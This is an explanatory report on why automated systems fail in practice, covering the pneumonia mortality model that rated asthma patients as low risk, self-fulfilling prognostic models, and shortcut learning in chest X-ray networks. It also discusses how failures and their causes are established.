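# Why AI systems fail in practice: real-world failures in robotics, vision, medicine and navigation

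## What an AI failure is and how one is established

An AI failure is an event in which an automated system, in ordinary use, does something its makers or users did not want, and harm or a risk of harm follows. Such failures go back at least to the industrial robots of the 1970s. They occur wherever software makes or guides decisions, such as in factories, hospitals, photo collections, maps and cars.

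In 1979 a machine that fetched castings from storage racks struck and killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. He had climbed into the racks to get parts himself while the machine was still running.

In 2015 Google Photos tagged pictures of two Black people as "gorillas". One of them posted the result online, and Google apologised.

In the 1990s, researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The models rated patients with asthma as low risk. Those patients had died less often because hospitals gave them more intensive care. The researchers caught the pattern before it guided anyone's treatment.

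In 2022 Philip Paxson died in North Carolina when he drove at night off a bridge that had collapsed years earlier. His family's lawsuit alleges that Google Maps directed him to the bridge.

The pneumonia case is a near miss, meaning a fault that someone found before it harmed anyone. Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), keeps the word "incident" for actual harm and classes near misses as "hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, counts "near harm" as an incident, as its editors explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists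 the boundary as unsettled. A study of how systems go wrong should include near misses alongside failures, because the faults are of the same kind and often somebody had time to study them properly.

### The chain from the world to the action

All four systems work as a series of steps. Sensors or records capture part of the world, and a model or program turns that data into an output. The system shows a label, raises an alarm or acts when a score passes a set threshold. Usually a person is also supposed to check. A fault in any one step can hurt someone even when the others work as intended.

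In an invented example, a town has a road underpass that floods. A camera photographs it every minute, and a model scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely the water is to be too deep for a car. If the score is above a set threshold, a motor lowers a barrier. An operator in a control room can see the picture and the score on a screen and can override the barrier.

A driver can end up in the water in at least six ways. First, the council may relay the road in pale concrete, which appeared in none of the training pictures, so the model's scores for wet road are too low. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. Second, condensation may blur the lens, and the model then gives a sensible score to a picture with no visible waterline. Third, if nearly all the floods in the training pictures happened at night, the model may have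 learned to give high scores to pictures with lit street lamps, so an afternoon flood, with the lamps off, scores only 0.2. The lamps are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but does not cause it and may not predict it elsewhere. Fourth, the model may give a real flood 0.6 when the council has already raised the threshold to 0.8 after complaints about needless closures. Fifth, the barrier may come down on time but trap a car that is already in the dip. Sixth, the model and the barrier may both work, but the operator, after a month of false alarms, raises the barrier for a driver who is honking.

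Real failures often require two of these at once. Suppose the score is wrongly low and the operator trusts it, even though brown water is plainly visible on the screen. The operator's error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, cites drivers who followed their navigation devices into water as a sign that human supervision is not a guaranteed failsafe.

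Machines that can crush people have protection that does not depend on anyone's judgement of a score. An interlock on the barrier's motor housing would cut the power whenever someone opened the cover. In a lockout, the technician isolates the motor from its energy source before starting work. Both are important in factories.

Whether the AI malfunctioned is therefore a poor test of whether it failed. In the fogged-lens case it did not malfunction, but the car still ended up under water. Perset and Aranda's definition allows for this by covering harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for how to investigate incidents, likewise includes among the possible causes a model that functions faithfully but produces a harmful output with no attacker involved. The paper also lists attacks, such as poisoned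 training data, which fall outside "ordinary use". Attacks seem to account for a minority of incidents. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) found some degree of malicious intent in eight of the 92 incidents then in one public collection.

### Learned models and fixed programs

Instead of the camera, the town could have used a float switch and one line of code that lowers the barrier if the water stands above 30 centimetres. In a fixed program like this, a person chooses the rule, writes it down, and can read it again after an accident.

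To build a learned model, developers collect training data, the past examples from which the model learns, and choose a target, the quantity it should predict. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, give the example of a spam filter. People label emails as "spam" or "not spam", and the system learns a mapping from the features of the emails to the labels, which it then applies to new emails. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the labels well. Nobody writes the model's rule, which, so far as there is one, is contained in those numbers.

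The choice of target matters. Suppose the town never measured the depth of the water and labels its pictures by whether the fire brigade received a call about a stranded car. The calls are a proxy, something measured in place of what the decision needs. At four in the morning there are no cars to get stranded, so nobody calls, and a road under a metre of water is labelled passable in the training data. A model can reproduce such labels almost perfectly and still be dangerous, and testing it on more pictures labelled the same way will not reveal the problem. Such a test can also miss shortcuts. External validation, which means testing on data from a place or time not used to build the model, is more likely to expose them. The town could use pictures from another underpass or from the following winter, along with real depth measurements.

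The difference also affects what an investigator can learn after a failure. In a fixed program, the investigator can find the faulty or missing line, but MITRE notes that even the designers of a learned model may not know which factors drive a decision, and someone has to work it out by experiment.

The two kinds have overlapped for decades. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a fault that engineers met in the 1970s and 1980s in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own coefficients while running. After a long quiet period, such a controller could suddenly start to oscillate and then settle again. During the quiet period, its input carried too little information to determine the coefficients, so they drifted. The behaviour came from the data, even though people had written every line of the program.

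### Whether fixed programs count as AI

Early factory robots mostly repeated movements that an engineer had programmed. Route finders use a procedure written entirely by programmers to search a stored map for the best path. Their only information about a road is its map attributes, which are recorded properties such as surface, width, clearance or closure. By a strict standard, two of the four opening cases may therefore not involve AI.

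European law supports the strict standard. The AI Act's recitals exclude systems that only execute rules defined by people from the definition of AI. The Commission's non-binding guidelines accordingly exclude database queries, ordinary spreadsheets, and chess programs that search ahead by a classical method and rate positions with a hand-written formula. The standard also makes sense apart from the law. If a machine kills someone because nobody fenced it in, calling the death an AI failure misplaces the blame. It also suggests the wrong remedy, because retraining a model would not make up for a missing fence.

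This boundary is hard to apply consistently. The same guidelines count expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) as AI, along with "search and optimisation methods". A route finder is a search method, but it is also arguably a classical heuristic, which the guidelines exclude. The OECD's *What is AI?* describes a continuum with no clear red line, and treats the chess machine Deep Blue as an AI system whose good moves come largely from its ability to search ahead. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's exclusion of a chess program. The Commission also concedes that some of the systems it excludes do infer, and it treats many years of established use as one sign that a system is only "basic data processing". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the length of use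 should be irrelevant. It is surely right, because a method works the same way however long people have used it.

A regulator has to draw a line somewhere because legal duties depend on it, but the line is much less useful for explaining failures. Five of the six links in the chain are the same on either side, and many systems have parts on both sides. For example, an automated car may recognise a pedestrian with a learned model and decide whether to brake by a written rule. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of system they are looking at, and the AI Incident Database warns its annotators that the judgement is sometimes difficult. The OECD notes that a simple system can still carry risk, although its safety may be easier to assure.

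This report therefore uses "AI failure" in the inclusive sense, to mean a failure of any automated system that turns input from the world into an output that a machine or a person acts on, whether its rules were learned from data or written by a programmer. Because the term covers very different systems, it matters in each case which kind was involved.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

Saying that a system fails often requires counting, and there is more than one thing to count. Suppose the underpass system runs through 1,000 storms, and the water gets too deep for cars in 20 of them.

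| | Water too deep | Road passable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier comes down | 18 (true positives) | 42 (false positives) | 60 |
| Barrier stays up | 2 (false negatives) | 938 (true negatives) | 940 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A false positive is an alarm or label that should not have been given, and a false negative is one that should have been given but was not. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects, here 18 of 20, or 90 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 18 of 60, or 30 per cent. Both figures are accurate for the same barrier over the same storms; they differ because they measure different things.

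The gap comes largely from the base rate, which is how common the target is among the cases examined. Here it is 2 per cent, so even a small error rate among the 980 harmless storms can produce more false alarms than there are floods. A low base rate also makes accuracy nearly useless as a measure. The system is right in 956 of 1,000 storms, while a barrier that never closed would be right in 980.

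Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. With a higher threshold, the system might catch 14 floods and close the road needlessly 10 times. Sensitivity drops to 70 per cent and positive predictive value rises to 58 per cent (14 of 24). Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a flooded car is than a detour, which statistics alone can't determine.

Researchers often report the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen other case. With 20 floods and 980 harmless storms, there are 19,600 pairs of one flood and one harmless storm. If the flood has the higher score in 17,640 of them, the AUC is 0.9. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures how well the model ranks cases, but it does not show where the council set the threshold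 or what the operator did.

### What the evidence can establish about cause

A system caused a harm if the harm would not have happened had the system behaved differently. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case. Paeth and colleagues, after years of editing incident records, conclude that even a developer with full access sometimes cannot determine whether the system caused the harm, because logs may be incomplete or lost.

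The test also tends to yield several causes at once. If the lens was fogged, the threshold was high and the operator was on the telephone, correcting any one of these might have saved the car. Safety researchers picture this as slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer of protection has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore advise looking at the properties of the whole system instead of searching for one root cause. This is sound advice for preventing the next accident, but it is less useful to a court or a family that wants to know who should have done what.

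Most of what the public knows about AI failures comes from five kinds of source. On what caused a failure, official investigations deserve the most trust, followed by peer-reviewed measurements, company statements, lawsuits and press reports, in that order.

Official investigators can often examine the machine, demand records and question the people involved. They can establish the sequence of events and which faults contributed, but how much they can establish depends on what evidence survives. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and access to the system as the key material, and Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records such as design changes and approvals. An investigation usually covers a single event, so it cannot show how often such failures happen. Its mandate also limits what it examines. A workplace inspector looking for breaches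 of safety law may stop after finding a missing machine guard, without examining the software.

Peer-reviewed measurement gives rates over many cases, and it can isolate a cause inside the model by changing one thing in the input and recording what happens to the output. It can rarely show that the model hurt a particular patient. It is also limited by how much access investigators have to the model. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, an investigator with the model's internals can trace outputs back to training data or compare the model with a known good copy, while one without them has to infer everything from behaviour. The paper treats even results from the internals as indicators, not automatic proof.

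Companies know the most about their systems' failures, but they also have the most reason to be selective about what they disclose. A company's admission of an embarrassing output is good evidence that the output occurred. Its explanation of the cause is much weaker evidence until someone outside the company has checked it, and an announced repair shows only that the company says it changed something.

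A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which the plaintiff's lawyers write in order to win and which establishes only what the plaintiff alleges. Documents and sworn testimony may come out later and establish much more. A judgment decides liability, which overlaps with technical cause but is not the same. A settlement may leave the cause unresolved.

AI failures are often known only because the press reported them. Press reports can establish what happened, when, and to whom, but journalists seldom have the system's logs. Press coverage also affects which failures become well known. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that collections drawn from the news over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English. A well-known case can therefore show how a failure happens, but it is weak evidence of how often such failures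 occur.

This order applies only to evidence about cause. For showing that an event took place, a screenshot in a newspaper can be better evidence than a journal article. Sometimes none of the five is enough. Mengesha and colleagues, who grade evidence on the amount of harm, keep a bottom grade for such cases, in which the analyst declines to give an estimate and reports that as a finding. It makes sense to do the same for causes. The claim about what Google Maps displayed to Philip Paxson that night remains an allegation because it rests on a complaint alone.

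## The pneumonia model that ranked asthma patients as low risk

Treating pneumonia in hospital costs far more than treating it at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) cites American estimates for 1994 of $7,517 per hospital patient and at most $421 per patient treated at home. Many patients recover at home on antibiotic tablets, but doctors have to identify them on arrival. In the 1990s a research group at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to do this with machine learning. A model would estimate each patient's chance of dying, and doctors would admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home.

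Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model to predict death during the first 60 days in hospital. They trained the models on the records of 9,847 adults and tested them on 4,352 more, all from stays in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988.

One of the eight methods was a rule learner, a program that searches the records for if-then statements. One of its rules put patients under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 in the low-risk group. The project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1 per cent of the "low risk" patients to die. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a version that met this standard. It marked 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died.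 It classified only 45 per cent of all patients correctly, because it put most of the survivors in the high-risk group. The clinicians could accept that, since a needless admission is a much smaller mistake than sending home someone who then dies.

The rule learner also produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors would find this odd, since asthma already makes breathing harder. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the rule. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project, but the 1995 and 1997 papers do not mention it. The published evidence for the rule is therefore his account from two decades later and a new model that found the same pattern in the old records.

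### Why the team gave up the more accurate model

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, whose weights nobody could read as rules. Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks had certainly done so too, but they report no test of this. A simple test would have been to change "no asthma" to "asthma" in a batch of records and see whether the network's scores fell. The presumption was still reasonable, because logistic regression had learned the same pattern. This standard statistical method gives each feature a single weight and adds up the results, and the weight for asthma was negative.

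The team could have repaired a network by, for instance, retraining it without the asthma patients or removing asthma from its inputs, but they worried about patterns they had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. Someone could find and remove such a pattern in a rule list or a logistic regression. The group therefore chose logistic regression over the networks for a planned clinical trial, and the case remained a near miss.

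Choosing logistic regression over the neural network probably lowered the AUC by about 0.02 or 0.03. Caruana and colleagues quote a larger gap on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. Those figures match the ones that Cooper and colleagues published in 2005, from a separate group of 2,287 patients and for a broader outcome than death. In that study, the AUC of logistic regression fell from 0.829 with 800 training cases to 0.774 with all 1,601. More data should not normally make a model worse, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that their way of selecting variables may have been at fault. On the 14,199 records from the 78 hospitals, the network led by only about 0.02.

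### Right about the records and wrong for the decision

Caruana and colleagues attributed the rule to hospitals sending pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care. An example with invented numbers shows why this makes the model dangerous.

In an illustrative group of 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, 20 per cent would die if doctors sent them home and 6 per cent would die if they went to intensive care. The hospitals in the records sent all 1,000 to intensive care, so a model trained on those records gives these patients a 6 per cent risk of death. This correctly describes what happened, but it is well below the average of about 11 per cent for all pneumonia patients in the records. A hospital that uses the score to decide on admission will therefore tend to send these patients home, and should then expect 200 deaths instead of 60.

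The decision to admit a patient should depend on the difference that admission makes. Suppose another 1,000 patients are very old and frail, and 130 of them would die if all were kept at home, compared with 120 if all were admitted.

| Invented group of 1,000 | Deaths at home | Deaths in hospital | Deaths that admission prevents | Model's risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 200 | 60 | 140 | 6% |
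| Very frail patients | 130 | 120 | 10 | 12% |

If the hospital has room for only one group and follows the score, it admits the frail patients, and 320 people die across the two groups. If it admits the patients with asthma instead, 190 die. The score ranks the groups in the wrong order for deciding whom to admit, even though both of its figures match the records.

More records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those patients had the same care. On their records, a model that predicts 6 per cent scores better than one that predicts 20 per cent. External validation would probably not reveal it either, since the pattern also holds at other hospitals that send asthma patients to intensive care. Many shortcuts in medical images, by contrast, can stop working at another hospital.

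Whether the model is wrong depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, the slides of a later talk, Caruana calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they usually get. He argues that someone has to repair it before a doctor uses it to choose that care.

### How far anyone tested the intensive-care explanation

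Caruana and colleagues state the explanation as fact but offer no data for it. They do not report how many asthma patients went to intensive care, or how those patients compared with the ones who did not. They also cite no source for saying that asthma patients have a much higher risk outside hospital. The study's records were poorly suited to testing the explanation, because none of the 46 features that Cooper and colleagues listed in 1997 describes a treatment or a stay in intensive care.

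Other explanations are possible. People with asthma may see a doctor sooner when their breathing gets worse, and doctors may admit them with milder pneumonia as a precaution. Because the database contains only people admitted to a hospital, the asthma group would then include many patients who were never very ill. The patients with asthma may also have been younger on average, but age is unlikely to fully explain their lower predicted risk, because the 2015 model has a separate term for age and still gives asthma a negative score.

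How to correct the model depends on which explanation is right. If intensive care saved these patients, their risk score should rise a lot. If they simply came in earlier or with milder disease, the increase may need to be smaller. If pneumonia were less deadly in people with asthma, raising the score would put people in hospital unnecessarily. That seems unlikely on medical grounds, but the records alone cannot rule it out. The later dataset of 2,287 patients would have allowed at least a partial check, because it includes people treated at home and the reasons for admission to intensive care. The 2005 paper uses it to compare models and estimate savings, but does not discuss the asthma rule.

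The intensive-care explanation is plausible and comes from people who knew the project well. Retellings often present it as a finding, but the published evidence isn't strong enough to support that.

### A model that an expert can read and edit

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 records, in which 1,542 patients (10.86 per cent) had died. They wanted a model about as accurate as the unreadable ones in which a doctor could still find something like the asthma rule. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

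g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because contributions to risk are easier to add up on that scale. The baseline is β₀. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and shows how much each value raises or lowers the total. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features, such as age and cancer, which a reader can view as a coloured map. The model had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and one for each of ten pairs that the training procedure selected from 1,035 candidates.

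The additive model's AUC on the test patients was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read, scored 0.846 and 0.849. The differences are small, but on these records the readable model was no less accurate than the others. Much of its gain over logistic regression seems to come from its curves. Medical experts had divided age, blood values and other variables into ranges for logistic regression, and when Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model those same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

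The asthma term was negative again, as were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s team had not recognised as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients get earlier or more care, and say this needs investigation before anyone changes the terms. Caruana's slides also list heart disease and an obstructed airway among the conditions that lowered the predicted risk.

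Other curves reflected how clerks had filled in the database. For many features, zero meant either that a result was normal or that nobody had recorded one, and the 1997 paper had already warned that the two could not be told apart. Heart rate was zero for 91 per cent of patients, and no recorded rate fell between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Most patients also had a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, and the model gave them a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. If so, the model's prediction depends partly on the doctor's first impression. If a hospital later stopped ordering the test to save money, the model would give its sicker patients the lower risk too.

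Editing the asthma term is easy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of death, and asthma contributes −0.5. An asthma patient who is average in every other way then has a total of −2.7, or a risk of about 6 per cent. An expert can delete the term, which returns the predicted risk to 10 per cent, or change it to, say, +0.8, which raises the total to −1.4 and the risk to about 20 per cent.

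Deleting the term requires no new information, but in this example it leaves the predicted risk at half of what the patient's risk would be at home. To arrive at +0.8, the expert needs to know how many asthma patients die without hospital care, which has to come from outside the records. An edited model also does worse on test data from the same hospitals because its predictions no longer match the outcomes there, so anyone who judges the edit by AUC will want to undo it.

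Caruana advises keeping suspect features such as asthma in during training rather than removing them beforehand, letting the model become as biased as it can, and editing it afterwards, because features overlap. The 46 features include wheezing and chronic lung disease. Without an asthma term, the model could wrongly lower its predicted risk through those two features instead, where the error is harder to see. Editing the asthma term may still leave some of the error in place, because the database's count of each patient's diseases also includes asthma.

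A more serious limit is that experts look for what surprises them. Any doctor would question a negative score for asthma. But if another condition tripled the risk of death at home, and hospital treatment reduced this to a modest increase, its curve would point upwards, as everyone expects. Nobody would correct it, although it would understate the danger of sending the patient home. Treatment has affected every outcome in the records to some degree, so there may be many terms like this. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causes. Predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86, and they cannot tell whether the jumps come from retirement, from doctors treating the very old differently, or (for the later one) from an artefact of the model.

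### Death as a proxy for needing a hospital

Predicting deaths perfectly would not have been enough to decide whom to admit, because a patient who survives pneumonia may still have needed hospital care. The project used death as a proxy for that need, and the researchers came to think it was too narrow. In their 2005 study, Cooper and colleagues instead predicted "dire outcomes", which they defined as death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, shock, or respiratory or cardiac arrest. Of 686 test patients, 79 had a dire outcome, but 45 of them did not die, so a model trained only on deaths would have counted them as good outcomes.

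The wider target also has a weakness. Intensive care was the only reason for counting 27 of the 79, and admission there depends partly on the doctor and on free beds. Because a cautious admission can count as a bad outcome, such a target might have raised the score for asthma instead of lowering it, which would have been safer for the patients, though only by luck.

The same network also learned to predict how long patients stayed in hospital and what their stay cost. Cooper and colleagues added these side tasks in training because they reasoned that patients who stayed longer were presumably at greater risk. The side tasks did little harm, because the model's output was still the chance of a dire outcome. Cost would be much riskier as the main target. It measures the care that patients received, so a very ill person who gets little care has low costs and would be ranked as low risk. The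 asthma patients, by contrast, were ranked as low risk because they had received so much care.

### When a harmful model keeps its good score

If the pneumonia model had been used unedited, somebody might have noticed the harm afterwards, because patients with asthma would have been sent home and died more often than their low scores predicted, and the AUC would probably have fallen. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically how other models can do harm without producing these signs.

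In their main example, which is hypothetical, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer to relieve symptoms. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the best prospects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because their predicted survival is lower. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital now treats only the patients who do not benefit.

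In an invented example, 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. Under the old policy, 40 of the fast group and 70 of the slow group survive six months. After the change, only 20 of the fast group survive, while the slow group still has 70 survivors. The model ranks every slow tumour above every fast one. Counting ties as half, its AUC, the usual measure of performance, rises from 0.65 to 0.75 even though 20 more patients die.

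A falling AUC is not a reliable warning either. Suppose a hospital that treated nobody for some condition starts treating the patients a model marks as high risk. If the treatment works, many of them avoid the predicted outcome and the AUC drops. An administrator who watches only the AUC might switch off a model that is saving lives. Retraining on the new records could be worse, because the next version would learn that these patients are low risk, as the pneumonia model did with asthma patients. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, interpreting a change in AUC requires knowing whether the predicted outcome is good or bad and whom the hospital treated before it used the model.

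They also examine calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates. If a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 40 per cent chance of survival, about 40 per cent of them survive. In the setting they analyse, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because if the old predictions still hold, using the model has changed nobody's outcome. In the radiotherapy example, calibration fails because the model gives the fast group a 40 per cent chance and only 20 per cent survive. It would also have failed if survival had risen to 60 per cent, so a failed check shows that outcomes changed but not whether they improved.

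These results apply to a simplified setting in which the model uses one new feature with two possible values, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Harmful cases still occurred in simulations with moderate treatment effects, sometimes with the AUC rising by more than 0.1, but a simulation cannot show how often this happens in real hospitals. The paper gives small cell lung cancer as an example of where it could happen, because doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. That is sensible if treatment would not help those patients, but a survival score alone cannot show whether it would.

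### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

One solution is to predict what would happen to a patient under a stated treatment. For the invented asthma patients, the model would predict a 20 per cent risk of death at home and a 6 per cent risk in intensive care, and a doctor who saw both figures would not send them home. In the original project, Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that their approach assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They were already planning to use data on patients treated in hospital and at home to build models that predict outcomes for each place of treatment.

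This is much harder than fitting another model. Doctors send sicker patients to hospital, so a plain comparison of death rates can make hospitals look dangerous. Statistical adjustment helps only if the records include the information doctors used to decide. If every patient with asthma went to intensive care, the records contain none who stayed at home, and no method can estimate the 20 per cent from them. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would answer the question, but Cooper and colleagues rejected that as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home.

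By 2005 the group had the data on home patients, but the network in that year's paper still gave one prediction per patient, regardless of where the patient was treated. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following its recommendations could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, while doctors had sent 280 home, and five people in each group had a dire outcome. However, 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital. The estimate assumes that they would have done equally well at home, which the asthma case calls into question. Cooper and colleagues state this assumption openly, call their results preliminary, and argue that the assumption is more tenable for patients at very low risk, which is true as long as hospital care is not the reason for the low risk.

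The 1997 paper suggests a fairer test, in which researchers would randomly choose which doctors see the model's predictions, then compare deaths, serious illness and admissions between the two groups of patients. This would measure how using the model affects patients, regardless of how well it predicts. Cooper and colleagues cite a similar controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. An average over 1,743 patients could hide harm to a small group such as those with asthma, so such a trial would need to report their deaths separately.

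## Medical image models that read the wrong part of the picture

The pneumonia model used 46 named features, so a doctor could find the asthma rule and delete it. A neural network for X-rays instead takes a grid of pixels, often 224 by 224, so it is much harder to spot when its score depends on something other than the disease.

### How a network learns a shortcut

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, half from sick patients and half from healthy ones. One of its scanners stamps a small mark in the corner of every image it takes. Staff usually send sicker patients to that scanner, so the mark appears on 90 per cent of the X-rays from sick patients and 10 per cent of those from healthy ones. Most sick patients also have a faint cloudy patch in the lung. Someone who went by the patch alone would correctly classify 85 per cent of each group.

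Both features predict the label, but the mark is easier to learn because it looks the same every time. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues explain that the usual training methods favour simple functions, and that the usual measure of error tends to make a network stop learning once it has one simple predictor.

In this example the mark is also the more reliable feature. If the two features err independently, they disagree on 220 of the 1,000 images, and the mark is right on 135 of those. A network with access to both would get the most answers right by always following the mark, so its answers would be the same as if it had ignored the lungs.

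The developers test the network on randomly set-aside images from the same hospital. The mark is linked to illness in those images too, so the network scores 90 per cent. At a second hospital, the scanner with the mark takes half of the X-rays, regardless of how ill the patients are.

| Invented hospital, 1,000 images | Sick, with mark | Sick, no mark | Healthy, with mark | Healthy, no mark | Correct by mark | Correct by lung patch |
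|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 900 (90%) | 850 (85%) |
| Second | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 500 (50%) | 850 (85%) |

Accuracy falls from 90 to 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss, and the network misses 250 of the 500 sick patients. The size of the fall also depends on how many healthy patients have the mark. If only 10 per cent of them had it at the second hospital, the network would still be right 70 per cent of the time.

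Geirhos and colleagues produced the same effect with a small network and pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with that arrangement but no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to tell them apart by position. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original arrangement, since the moons were smaller, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule a network has learned.

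### The tank story

Textbooks often illustrate shortcuts with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a network to find tanks among trees, and it gets every photograph right. It then fails on new photographs, because the photographer had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others in sunshine.

The tank story is unverified. Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008) repeats it but cautions that it might be apocryphal. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions going back to the early 1990s, reports that years of searching turned up no primary source. The versions disagree on whether the photos of tanks or the photos of empty woods were sunny, and in some of them the network learned the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in a 1992 paper, but Hubert left that word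 out when he retold it in a book.

The essay does identify a real project to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, which Philco-Ford worked on for the Army in 1962 and 1963. Laveen Kanal, who worked on it, recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no failure. The AI Incident Database still lists the tank story as an incident, and files *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* as a report on it.

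### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for external validation.

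| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The combined network scored 0.931 when the test mixed Mount Sinai and NIH images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The separate scores were about the same as those of the networks trained at a single site, so the 0.931 is not evidence of a large gain from having more data.

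Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. Mount Sinai supplied 91 per cent of the two sites' images with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80 per cent of those without it. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, without examining any of them, gives an AUC of 0.861.

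A network that Zech and colleagues trained to tell the sites apart correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, but it could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

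That showed that a pneumonia network could use the hospital as a shortcut. To test whether it would, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two sites and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, and varied only how the cases were divided between the sites. When both sites had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those sites and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two sites and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the shortcut, because the researchers changed how useful it was and little else.

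The Indiana figures are less certain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the combined network runs from 0.745 to 0.885. That network scored highest of the three in Indiana, so pooling the data may have helped, even though it inflated the score at the hospitals that supplied the training data.

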